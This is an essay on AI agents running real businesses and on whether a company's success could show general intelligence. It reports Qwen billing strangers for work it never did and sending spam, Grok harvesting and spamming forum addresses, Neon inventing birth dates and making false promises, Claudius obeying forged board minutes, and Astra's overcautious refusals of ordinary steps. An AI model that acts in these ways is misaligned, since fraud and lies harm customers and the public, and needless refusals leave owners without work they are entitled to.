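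Seymour Cash did not prevent a second collapse. A reporter showed Claudius a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the Journal's employees. She added forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

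A human manager who received the same minutes would probably have phoned a director. Claudius and Cash had no reliable way to check who ultimately controlled their company, so anyone who could imitate a board could take it over. An owner who never intervenes would make this problem worse, since nobody would be there to deny having sent the orders.

The experiment lasted three weeks, and the Journal's article, which To Vima republished, describes the business as "now bankrupt". The Journal gave the loss as hundreds of dollars in its headline, but Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reported a loss of more than $1,000. The result shows that the reporters needed little effort to break Claudius. Because they were trying to break it, the result is a poor estimate of what Claudius would have lost with ordinary customers.

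### A shop, a café and a claim about humans

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and human staff. Before Luna took over Andon Market, Andon Labs had chosen the shop's location, which is one of the most important decisions a shopkeeper makes.

Luna's $100,000 budget comes to less than $2,800 a month over the shop's three-year lease, which is less than one full-time employee earns on San Francisco's minimum wage. The shop would therefore need healthy sales to last through the lease on its starting budget. If Andon Labs ever had to put in more money, it would be deciding whether the shop survived.

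Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and had an AI agent called Mona run it. People still made the coffee, but Mona had what PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes as full operational authority. Mona's budget was about $21,000, and early sales came to about $5,700.

After the initial boom, sales fell. By November 2026 the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and running the AI model often cost as much as the café earned, or more. If nine customers each spend $8 and Mona's model costs $72 that day, nothing is left for wages, rent or coffee beans. A human manager would cost far more than $72 a day, but could also serve the customers.

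The café's early success may have been partly due to curiosity. People will visit an AI-run café once to see what it is like, and journalists will write about it, but few will return for that reason. Opening sales are therefore weak evidence that an AI can run an ordinary café, particularly when the café is the first of its kind in a city.

In June 2026, after the café opened but before its quiet autumn, Petersson was optimistic about vending machines. He said in an interview published by Fortune (2026) that the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". Of its performance after a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

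He may be right about that machine. Its customers work in one building, they can ask for whatever they want, and by then many had stopped trying to cheat it. A skilled human might not do much better than a competent AI in such a small business. But neither of Anthropic's reports compares Claudius with a human running the same shop, and in the second one Anthropic acknowledges that its agents "still needed a great deal of human support". In Andon Labs' own simulator, the best models earn only about a quarter of what the company thinks a good strategy could. Petersson's claim also doesn't apply to the café, where the difficulty was attracting customers.

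### Buying a business instead of starting one

An AI that takes over an established business does not have to find its first customers. Skyfall, an AI company, reported in November 2026 on Steve-001, an AI that ran three purchased businesses while a human owner approved its major decisions. Monthly revenue at one business had risen by 127.7%. At another, it was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to judge.

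These are among the best results reported for an AI running real businesses, but they concern revenue, not profit. Suppose a business takes in $10,000 a month and spends $1,000 of that on advertising. If it raises its revenue by 127.7%, to $22,770, by spending $15,000 on advertising, its owner is worse off.

Some of the growth may also be due to the human owner's decisions. A new owner often finds easy improvements, such as raising a price that has not changed for years. To measure what the AI added, someone would have to give similar businesses to human managers and compare the results.

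### Agents told to make as much money as they could

Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents in working businesses, gave them much more freedom. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had its own computer, an email account, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a payment card. It was told to "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

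After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Saul had made some useful changes to the code, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Saul's balance fell from $350 to $250.50, but Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, so most of the loss presumably came from fees for the model. The model read about 321 million tokens, or word fragments.

In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs ran a larger trial, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave seven models a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unsolicited emails that service providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers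 from an online forum and sent them spam.

If a few of the strangers had paid before anyone noticed, Qwen might have made the highest profit of the seven. A company test that measured only the bank balance would then have ranked it first because of fraud.

Nearly all of the other agents went to the opposite extreme and chose to sleep for most of the trial. One, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break. An agent can safely pause while it waits for customers to reply, but an agent running a new business with no customers has no replies to wait for.

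### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published the results of Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had to build five businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Unlike the shop and the café, these businesses had no premises, and the models had to come up with the ideas themselves.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments online. The agents could use a browser, email and web hosting, and could start sub-agents. They could not contact strangers who had not asked to hear from them, which ruled out the spam that Bottleneck Labs had seen. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

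The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, and ten never made a sale. The table shows Andon Labs' result for each business, with the number of sales if there were any.

| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up: −$177 (4 sales) | Exhibit Volume: −$18 | Giltpost: −$303 |
| Tacky & Bright: −$95 | Shack Atlas: −$30 | Pine & Crew: −$130 |
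| Translated by Tomorrow: −$104 (1 sale) | Jolly Take: −$81 | Hearthwish: −$273 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs: −$503 (2 sales) | Gathered Portrait: −$254 | DayRun Print: −$311 |
| Rescheck Desk: −$134 (4 sales) | Nolan Drawing Office: −$64 | ClearLoad: −$265 (1 sale) |

Together the businesses took in $825.91 from 12 sales and lost $2,742. Claude made 11 of the sales, worth $697.91. Two funeral programme orders brought in $338, and four reports that builders need for energy-code permits brought in $316. Claude's other five sales, from the Santa and translation businesses, came to about $44.

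Of the 15 businesses, the funeral business had the highest revenue and the largest loss. If its costs were its revenue plus its loss, it spent about $841 to earn $338. No business came close to using up its $1,000, so none went bankrupt.

These losses exclude the fees for running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, which lasted about as long, model fees came to around $2,800 for seven agents, or about $400 each, while the agents spent about $360 in total on everything else. If each of the 15 businesses had also cost $400 in fees, the total would have been $6,000, more than twice the published loss. The two trials used different models and software, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

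### Why the top-ranked model sold nothing

MMM-Bench ranks models by average profit, so a model that lost a little money could rank above one that sold a lot but lost more. The next table adds a hypothetical player that does nothing. Spending is revenue plus losses and excludes the cost of the models.

| Player | Average result per business | Total revenue | Total spending | Revenue per $1 spent |
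|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle player | $0 | $0 | $0 | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | $0 | $447 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | $698 | $1,711 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | $128 | $1,410 | $0.09 |

Astra won without making a sale. It spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but a player that did nothing would have beaten it by $89 per business.

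Astra's reasoning was sound if its advertisements were going to lose money. An agent should pay for another click on an advertisement only if the click brings in more than it costs:

expected profit per click = chance of a sale × profit on a sale before advertising − cost of the click

If one visitor in 50 buys, and each sale makes $60 before advertising, an agent can pay up to $1.20 per click without losing money. At $2 a click, it loses 80 cents per click on average and does better to stop buying ads at that price.

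But Astra had little evidence of how many visitors would buy. Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The conclusion happened to be a good one for this contest, since none of the more active businesses made a profit either, but a human founder with the same outlook would never start a business.

MMM-Bench's short deadline rewarded pessimism, because almost everything a new business learns in its first three days is worth more later. Suppose a founder spends $300 finding out which advertisement works, and then earns $20 a day from it. After three days the business is down $240, so MMM-Bench would rank this founder below someone who spent nothing. The business would break even on day 15 and be up $7,000 after a year.

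Vending-Bench 2 charges a daily fee, so a model that stays idle loses money. Andon Labs could discourage idleness in MMM-Bench by charging rent, running the businesses for months, or requiring a minimum number of sales before it ranks a model. Suleyman's test and Fridman's billion-dollar company don't need such a change, since an idle model would fail both.

Claude would have ranked first by a wide margin on revenue, but an agent could raise its revenue by spending all of its $1,000 on advertising. Revenue per dollar spent is a better measure here. Claude also ranks first on that measure, though it earned only 41 cents for each dollar it spent.

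### What the models refused to do and what they asked of humans

Humans were not supposed to help the businesses, but Faisal also reports that Astra asked for human help 21 times and that Claude sent some tasks to a person. The ban apparently covered running the business but allowed agents to ask for help with chores they could not or would not do. Neon did some of these tasks itself.

Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Its caution is understandable, since accepting terms can create a contract and an AI has no legal standing to make one in its own name. But hardly any online business can operate without accepting terms, so Astra needed a human for steps that most founders complete in seconds. It was equally strict about the 24-hour delivery rule and turned away paying customers because of it, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

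The other two models differed when sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. Claude refused to enter a false one, which it called "a false statement about identity". Neon made up a birth date twice. It also promised customers things it did not yet have.

Neon was therefore the most independent model partly because it gave false answers. An honest AI has no correct answer to a form that demands a birth date, so it has to ask a human or give up. If a test measures autonomy by counting requests for help, a dishonest agent scores better. A company test could deal with this by giving every business a human representative who completes identity checks and makes no decisions, or by counting a false statement as a more serious failure than a request for help.

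Neither dishonesty nor excessive caution led to a profit. Neon, which had more freedom of action than its competitors, made one sale, for $128, and Astra, which was more cautious than the rules required, made none. Claude refused to lie and still outsold them both, so honesty was not what held the businesses back.

### Where the businesses went wrong

Manipulation by customers did the most damage in the office shops. Anthropic found that people could persuade Claudius over Slack to give them discount codes, and that it gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. In the second phase, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted to name the CEO "Big Dawg". Another suggestion changed the name to "Big Mihir", after a member of staff. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's organisers had to take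 back control.

Anthropic suspects that training made Claudius gullible. Developers train models to be helpful, and Claudius ran its shop like a friend who wants to be nice. But in the first phase it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, while a request for a cheaper drink looks like an ordinary chance to help.

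Memory failures were common in the longer trials. An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a good point and announced it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At Andon Market, Luna similarly forgot about the staff handbook.

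In its strangest episode, Claudius also recalled events that had never happened. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After customers pointed out that it had no body, it emailed Anthropic's security team. Claudius finally noticed that it was April Fool's Day, invented a meeting in which security staff had told it that the episode was a joke, and went back to work.

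Anthropic could not establish what caused this, and newer models have better memory and tools. But at 77 hours, MMM-Bench is too short to show whether they still have the problem, because an agent could behave consistently for that long and still forget its pricing policy after six weeks.

Problems with access and identity are different because they depend on other people's rules as much as on the AI. Claudius could not pay suppliers because Anthropic did not let it. Qwen lost its email service for sending spam, as a human would have. Astra and Claude ran into forms and contracts written for humans to fill in. Those obstacles could disappear without any improvement in AI if banks and websites let a company's agent sign up openly.

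Judgement about demand is harder to supply from outside. A customer once offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the United States. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of about $85. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. During the first phase, it raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit.

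The models in MMM-Bench were better at this, but not good enough. About 94% of Claude's revenue came from funeral programmes and building-permit reports, which people need by a fixed date and may not know how to produce. Those were sensible markets for a business that had to deliver within a day. Persuading visitors to buy was harder. All 12 sales in the contest came through Google's advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's bought something, compared with the roughly 4% that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by humans.

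That difference accounts for nearly all of Claude's loss. If 4% of the same clicks had led to sales, Claude would have made about 26 sales instead of 11, and earned roughly $1,640 in revenue against $1,711 in spending. The real gap would be somewhat wider because extra orders bring extra costs. Few human founders, moreover, reach a typical rate in their first three days. Still, the estimate helps explain why Andon Labs concluded that the best models are getting close to running a profitable business, even though none has yet done so in its contest.

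## Does running a company show general intelligence?

If an AI-run business does go on to make a lasting profit, supporters of the company test would treat that as sufficient evidence of AGI. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Running a company takes many different abilities.
2. Markets are open-ended and competitive, so an AI cannot succeed by repeating memorised answers.
3. Lasting success is not luck.
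4. No human supplied an ability that the AI lacked.

If all four premises are true, the argument goes, an AI whose company succeeds must be generally intelligent. The essay *AGI Won't Pass a Test. It'll Build a Company* makes the strongest version of the claim, that building a company from nothing takes "every cognitive capability at once". Each premise is true of some businesses and false of others, so how strong the argument is depends on the details of the test.

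### How many abilities a company needs

CEO-Bench provides some evidence that business success reflects several abilities, at least among language models. Chen and colleagues designed it to combine long-term planning, finding information in noisy data, adapting to change and coordinating many decisions. They also measured some of these skills separately. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the three highest earners, forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weaker models did, and put a larger share of their advertising money into the channels that worked best.

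The same pattern may not hold for other kinds of software, since CEO-Bench's rule-based program earned more than every model without forecasting anything. A person who can quickly multiply six-digit numbers is probably good at other mathematics too, but a pocket calculator is faster and can do little else. People may use many abilities for a task that a machine can do with one or two.

Competition makes a fixed plan less effective, but not useless. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight simulated companies compete for the same customers for 500 days. Each started with $500,000, and AI models set the prices, ordered stock, bought advertising and funded research. The researchers also entered a program with fixed rules, which they had chosen through trials in 75 simulated markets. GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average gain of $116,940. The program lost an average of $47,300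 but still ranked fourth of nine, ahead of five AI models. Those five models can write code and discuss a novel, which the program cannot, so the ranking by profit placed a narrow system above several broader ones.

Real businesses can be narrow too. A trading firm may need little beyond predicting prices, and Kahn points out that a successful business might not require all human cognitive skills. An online shop, for example, could do without visual processing if its suppliers described every product in words. An AI with no visual ability could then pass a company test but score at most 90% on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues. Language Log adds that people in other fields might judge capability by whether an AI can manage a lawsuit or a home renovation, or design and publish a psychology experiment.

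Supporters can reply by restricting the kinds of business that count, as the essay does when it rules out trading and gambling. A company that designs products, recruits staff, negotiates with factories and defends itself in court does need a wide range of abilities. But its profit shows only that the work was good enough for customers to pay for. The evidence of breadth comes from the variety of the work, which testers could examine directly.

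Critics can also make the test impossible to pass by dismissing each business as too simple after an AI has run it. UNLEASH (2026) predicted that if Skyfall doubled the revenue of a small software business, the lesson would be that running one "was mostly administration all along". That may be true, but a critic could say the same of any business. Supporters and critics of the test would need to agree beforehand on which businesses require broad ability.

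### Whether an AI could pass from memory

AI models can do well on a fixed test by memorising it, so Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* argues for testing them in live markets instead. Models can't have memorised future prices. Memorisation is a particularly serious problem for tests based on old financial data. Models can recall particular share prices and company earnings from their training, and can sometimes recognise a company even when the testers have hidden its name (Benhenda, 2026).

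An AI running a company in a live market can't memorise the answers, but it can still memorise a method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an argument by François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, that benchmark performance measures skill rather than intelligence. With enough training data, developers can give a system skill even if it has no general ability to reason. Suppose an AI has read thousands of guides to selling phone cases and practised in simulated shops. It might sell phone cases at a profit next year, despite new customers and prices, but be unable to learn any other trade.

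Supporters can answer that competitors will learn a well-known method too, so profits will shrink until only sellers with new ideas make money. This is a good reply for crowded markets, but a weaker one for a town's only launderette, which can use the same method for decades. An AI could also succeed by being cheaper than human managers instead of more inventive. If human managers cost $200 a day and an AI costs $10, the AI's shop may survive at prices that would put its competitors out of business.

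### The most that luck can do

Suleyman's test requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. A player has no edge if none of its bets makes money on average. If it also cannot go into debt, its chance of passing is at most 10%, whatever strategy it uses:

1. No bet makes money on average, so the player's average final wealth, across all possible outcomes, is at most $100,000.
2. Let p be the probability that the player finishes with at least $1 million. Those outcomes contribute at least p × $1,000,000 to the average.
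3. The other outcomes cannot reduce the average below that amount, because the player never has less than zero.
4. Therefore p × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, so p ≤ 10%.

The player can reach this limit by staking the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet that has a 1 in 10 chance of paying $1 million and otherwise pays nothing. *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) gives both the limit and the bet that reaches it for any target, not just a tenfold gain.

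The limit also covers a player who reaches $1 million and then loses it. That player could have stopped at $1 million, and stopping does not create an edge, so the same proof applies. The general result is called Ville's inequality. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes its use in modern statistics.

A smaller starting sum makes luck a less likely explanation for an AI's success. The essay proposes giving the AI only $100, because with $100,000 "the capital does half the work". An AI with no edge has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning $100 into $1 million. But the starting sum has to include any money the AI raises later. If it raises $500,000 from investors and finishes with $1 million, it has only about doubled the money, which one fair bet can do half the time.

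The limit rises when ordinary investments grow. At 8% a year, $100,000 becomes about $104,000 in six months, which raises the limit to 10.4%. Over decades, growth at that rate is enough to reach the target without luck.

A narrow program with a real edge can break the 10% limit easily. Suppose a program finds a bet that pays even money and wins 55% of the time. It stakes $10,000 at a time, so it starts with 10 stakes and needs 100. The standard formula for its chance of reaching the target before going broke is:

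chance of success = (1 − r¹⁰) / (1 − r¹⁰⁰), where r = 0.45 / 0.55

The program would have about an 87% chance of reaching Suleyman's financial target, and would need fewer than 800 bets on average. It would reach the target more reliably than most human entrepreneurs, even though it can do nothing but bet.

Shafer also shows that the factor by which a betting strategy multiplies its money is a likelihood ratio. A tenfold gain is evidence with a ratio of 10 against the hypothesis that the odds were fair. It doesn't support AGI by the same factor, because a narrow program can also have an edge.

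### How much one success should change our minds

Suppose that before a test we think a system has a 5% chance of being AGI, and that an AGI would pass 80% of the time while other systems would pass 10% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the 10% is an assumed average for systems short of AGI, some of which may have an advantage on the test.

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. This raises the odds of AGI from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. That is about six times the earlier probability, but the system is still more likely not to be AGI. Three independent passes have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which raises the probability to about 96%.

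The result is very different if someone makes many attempts and reports only the best.

| What the testers report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, announced beforehand, which passed | 8 | 30% |
| Three independent attempts, which all passed | 512 | 96% |
| The best of 10 attempts, which passed | 1.5 | 7% |
| The best of 100 attempts, which passed | 1.00003 | 5% |

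A system that passes 10% of the time has a 99.997% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. An AGI is also almost certain to pass at least once, so an announcement that one attempt succeeded is almost no evidence that the system is an AGI. If the testers published all 100 results, we could easily distinguish the two, since an AGI would pass about 80 times and the other system about 10.

This kind of selection is likely in practice because an AI can start companies so cheaply. Warner (2026), in *Did you make it ok*, reports that agents on the platform Polsia had built 1,682 companies by March 2026 from ideas that humans supplied. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit through luck, the chance of at least one hit would be 81%. Journalists would write about the hit and ignore the rest. The economist Merton Miller made the same argument about famous investors, saying that if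 10,000 people try to pick winning shares, one of them will score "a great coup" by chance alone (quoted in *Warren Buffett Oracle or Orang-utan*, Significance).

A trading contest in late 2025 shows how quickly apparent skill can disappear. In the first season of Alpha Arena, Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Partway through, two had more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same assets and found that it did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time. The market then turned, and four models finished with losses and two with small gains. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck.

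Selecting the top performers can favour worse players. Suppose 100 careful sellers and 100 gamblers each start with $100,000. Sixty careful sellers double their money, the best result in that group. Ten gamblers finish with $1 million and the rest lose everything, so every millionaire is a gambler. *A normative theory of luck* argues that higher performance can indicate lower merit as well as greater luck.

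### When three passes are not independent

The 96% figure holds only if each pass is new evidence, but one success often makes the next easier. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010) studied venture-backed founders and counted a company as successful if it went public. Founders who had already succeeded had a 30% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who had failed before.

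Some of that advantage is skill. For example, the study found that founders who had started a company in a good industry and year were more likely to do so again. But investors, employees and customers also prefer founders with a record of success, which can help even those who were only lucky the first time.

An AI could benefit in the same way. Suppose the fame from passing once raises a non-AGI system's chance of passing again from 10% to 40%, while an AGI's chance stays at 80%. The second and third passes then each have a likelihood ratio of 2. The combined ratio for all three passes falls from 512 to 32, and the probability of AGI is 63% instead of 96%.

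A bigger problem is that repeating a test in the same market can't rule out a system that is good only at that market. Suppose nine out of ten systems short of AGI can never pass, while the tenth has a trick that always works in that market. A randomly chosen non-AGI system still has a 10% chance of passing once, but if it does, it will pass every time. An AGI passes all three tests with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Three passes are therefore only 5.1 times as likely from an AGI as from a non-AGI system, and the probability of AGI rises to 21%. This is lower than the 30% after one pass because the system with the trick always passes again, while an AGI sometimes fails.

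### A viral success and a lasting company

Some people think an AI has already passed Suleyman's test. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* gives the example of Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released in 2024 to debate and post on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The agent then promoted GOAT, a cryptocurrency based on a joke, whose total value rose above $800 million. The agent's wallet grew to more than $1 million.

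This was at least a twentyfold gain, which a player with no edge could achieve at most 5% of the time. But Truth Terminal did not create the currency, and promoting it took far fewer abilities than designing, making and selling a product. Much of the public's interest probably came from the novelty of an AI with money. Other agents may also have promoted currencies that nobody bought. The success also did not have to last, just as Huang's imaginary billion-dollar company did not have to last "forever".

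Years of success are better evidence than a few good weeks, but each additional year adds less because one good year makes another more likely. Ivey Business Journal's *Where Have You Gone, Joe DiMaggio?* describes a study of more than 17,000 companies on American stock exchanges between 1966 and 2006. A company in the top tenth for return on assets had a 49% chance of staying there the following year. At that rate, about 1 in 600 of these companies would stay in the top tenth for nine more years. If each year's result were independent of the last, the figure would be 1 in a billion.

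The researchers simulated the whole market 1,000 times to see how many long runs of success these year-to-year probabilities would produce. To keep the chance of a false positive below 10%, they required a company with ten years of data to rank in the top tenth every year. They also checked companies that 11 studies of business success had presented as successful. Only 30 of the 150 they could classify met their standard.

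Lasting success is not all luck, however. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, found more companies with sustained high performance than a random process would produce. They also found that enough companies looked superior by chance to fool many observers. Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, argue that judging a company's abilities from its record requires allowing for cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success easier. For example, a shop that gains a good reputation in its first year may keep attracting customers even if its manager gets worse.

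A ten-year test would also be awkward to run on AI because the developer would probably replace the underlying model many times, as the people behind Andon Market have already done. The result would then come from a series of models, and the last one might have contributed little to it.

The problems an AI faces during the test matter more than the test's length. An AI that copes with the loss of its main supplier, a cheaper competitor and the need to replace its best-selling product within two years has shown much more ability to adapt than one that rents out the same flat for ten years and may never face a new problem. Testers could set a minimum period and extend it until several such shocks have occurred.

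### Ability borrowed from other people

A company can also succeed because of abilities that its AI does not have. An AI with $100,000 could pay an agency $30,000 to choose a product, design it and run the advertising. Human executives hire experts too, and choosing and supervising them well is a skill. The company's success would show that the AI has this skill, but not that it could design a product itself.

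Hiring a warehouse worker does not weaken the evidence much, but hiring a lawyer or designer does, because they supply the kind of thinking that the test is supposed to measure. Testers could ban the AI from buying that kind of work. They could also give a simple program the same budget and access to the same outside agency. If the program did nearly as well as the AI, most of the credit would belong to the agency.

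People can also build their own abilities into the harness. Language Log notes that we don't usually treat a trading system's success as a measure of its own intelligence rather than its designer's. If a developer writes a pricing formula for bookshops into a harness, some of the bookshop's profit is due to the developer. The essay argues that AI companies mainly lack infrastructure, such as persistent memory and ways for agents to coordinate. Such general tools are less of a problem, as long as the developer stops changing them before learning what business the AI will run.

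An AI that takes over an existing company benefits from the former owner's work. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reports that Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software business and double its revenue in six months. Revenue at one business it bought more than doubled, but that is not evidence that Skyfall's AI could have started the business.

The effect of publicity, which may have helped the Stockholm café at first, is harder to remove. Concealing the AI might be dishonest, and in some places illegal. Testers could instead choose a business whose buyers care mostly about price, such as wholesale packaging, or ignore sales until the novelty has worn off. Comparing the AI's company with others that started in the same industry and year would also help, because a company that starts during a boom may succeed partly because of the boom. Lerner reports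 that 52% of computer start-ups founded in 1983 eventually went public, but only 18% of those founded in 1985.

Crime is another way to make money without a good business. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* objected that people who can turn $100,000 into $1 million have existing wealth, criminal networks or luck. Fraud can take skill, especially in persuasion, but stolen money is not evidence that an AI can make something people want. Testers should exclude illegal gains from the score and keep checking for them for some time after the test, since victims may not notice right away.

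Legal profits can also come at other companies' expense. In *CEO Arena*, GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of $131,550 more than the fixed program did in the same position, but with Sol in the market, the eight companies together earned $89,660 less. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) asks whether a profit-based definition of AGI should require the AI to create new economic value. It probably should if the aim is to measure benefit to society, but the requirement seems unnecessary for measuring intelligence, because taking customers from a capable rival requires skill, just as winning at chess does.

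### Success in many unrelated industries

Supporters have a strong answer to the problem of narrow tricks, which is to require the same system to succeed in several unrelated industries. A method for predicting share prices doesn't help run a language school. If testers fix the AI and its harness first, then choose the industries at random, developers cannot prepare a separate trick for each one. The passes are then much closer to independent, and the 96% figure becomes more reasonable.

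Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* asks how often an AI would have to succeed, given that human founders who make $1 million often fail with their next company. Under the earlier assumptions, four independent passes would raise the probability of AGI from 5% to 99.5%. Adding one failure, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22, would lower it to about 98%.

However, the industries may have more in common than they appear to. A furniture shop, a language school and a bookkeeping firm all need prices, advertising, accounts and polite emails. An AI that is good at these could run all three if it hired people to make the furniture and teach the classes. The test would be broader if the AI also had to do the thinking work inside each company, such as designing the chairs, teaching Spanish and preparing the tax returns.

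With that addition, the test comes close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. It is further from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because an AI that relies on written notes instead of long-term memory could still pass.

### Whether anything is left to ask

A behaviourist might reply that intelligence is only a matter of performance, so if an AI can start companies, satisfy customers and recover from setbacks, it is pointless to ask whether it is really intelligent or only appears to be. Turing and Suleyman both designed their tests to avoid that question.

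This is a good reply to someone who admits that an AI can do everything a person can but still denies that it is intelligent. It doesn't answer the objection about breadth, which is also about performance. "General" describes performance across many tasks, and running a company tests only some of them.

Whether running a company shows general intelligence also depends on how the AI learned to do it. Suppose two AIs run equally profitable bakeries. One trained on a million simulated bakeries, while the other learned the trade in a month from a few books and some customers. Chollet would call the second more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Profits don't show this difference, but a behaviourist can still observe it by giving both AIs an unfamiliar business and measuring how much practice each needs.

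### The version closest to sufficient evidence

The company test that comes closest to being sufficient would work like this:

- An independent group fixes the AI and its general-purpose harness, then draws at least four unrelated industries at random.
- The AI starts a new company in each with a small sum of money, and the group counts any later investment as part of that sum.
- The AI makes all the decisions and does all the thinking work. It may pay people only for physical work.
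- The companies run for at least two years, and longer if they have not yet faced serious changes in their markets.
- The group publishes every attempt, excludes illegal gains, and compares the profits with those of human managers and simple programs that start with the same resources.

An AI that passed would almost certainly be AGI in the sense of doing a wide range of paid work as well as people do. Testers would still need to check the abilities that the companies never used before concluding that it had the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. The tests proposed by Suleyman and Fridman are much weaker, because each requires only one success and allows human help. Passing either for the first time would justify testing the system further, but not declaring that AGI had arrived.

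## Could AGI exist without fully automated companies?

Failure in business might prove that an AI is not AGI, even if success does not prove that it is. Similarly, if AGI existed, companies across the economy would use it to replace their managers, so the absence of fully automated companies would mean that AGI does not exist. In 2025 the consulting firm BCG wrote that no company run entirely by AI agents existed yet. Andon Labs' shop and café don't qualify as fully automated, because people kept ultimate control.

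The argument that AGI requires such companies has five steps:

1. An AI as able as people could do every job in a company, including the chief executive's.
2. A company that used it for every job would be cheaper and faster than one that employed people.
3. Cheaper and faster companies take customers from their rivals, so other owners would have to automate or close.
4. Fully automated companies would therefore appear soon after AGI.
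5. There are none, so AGI does not exist.

Some definitions of AGI make the first step true automatically. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do without supervision, including "founding and running new companies". Byrnes wrote in 2025 that a language model told to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn". On this definition, an AI that cannot run a company is not AGI. But the definition requires only the ability, which an AI could have without ever being put in charge of a company.

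### Why automated firms would win

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the strongest case for the second and third steps. He assumes that AGI already exists and imagines a firm in which AIs hold every job. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs will have because they are software.

The main advantage is that firms could copy a skilled AI as often as they liked, whereas they struggle to find and train skilled people. If it cost $10 million to train an AI as an expert in tax law and a firm ran 10,000 copies, the training would cost $1,000 per copy. A firm could also copy its best manager, or a whole team that works well together. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every product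 plan and negotiate every contract, and none would be pursuing its own career.

Copies could also merge what they learn. A human chief executive relies on summaries that leave out most of what employees know. Patel's central AI would absorb the experience of all its copies, so a lesson from one customer in Osaka could change how the firm treated customers everywhere. The firm could use more computing for important decisions. Patel suggests that it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for Google's chief executive, since a single good strategic decision can be worth billions.

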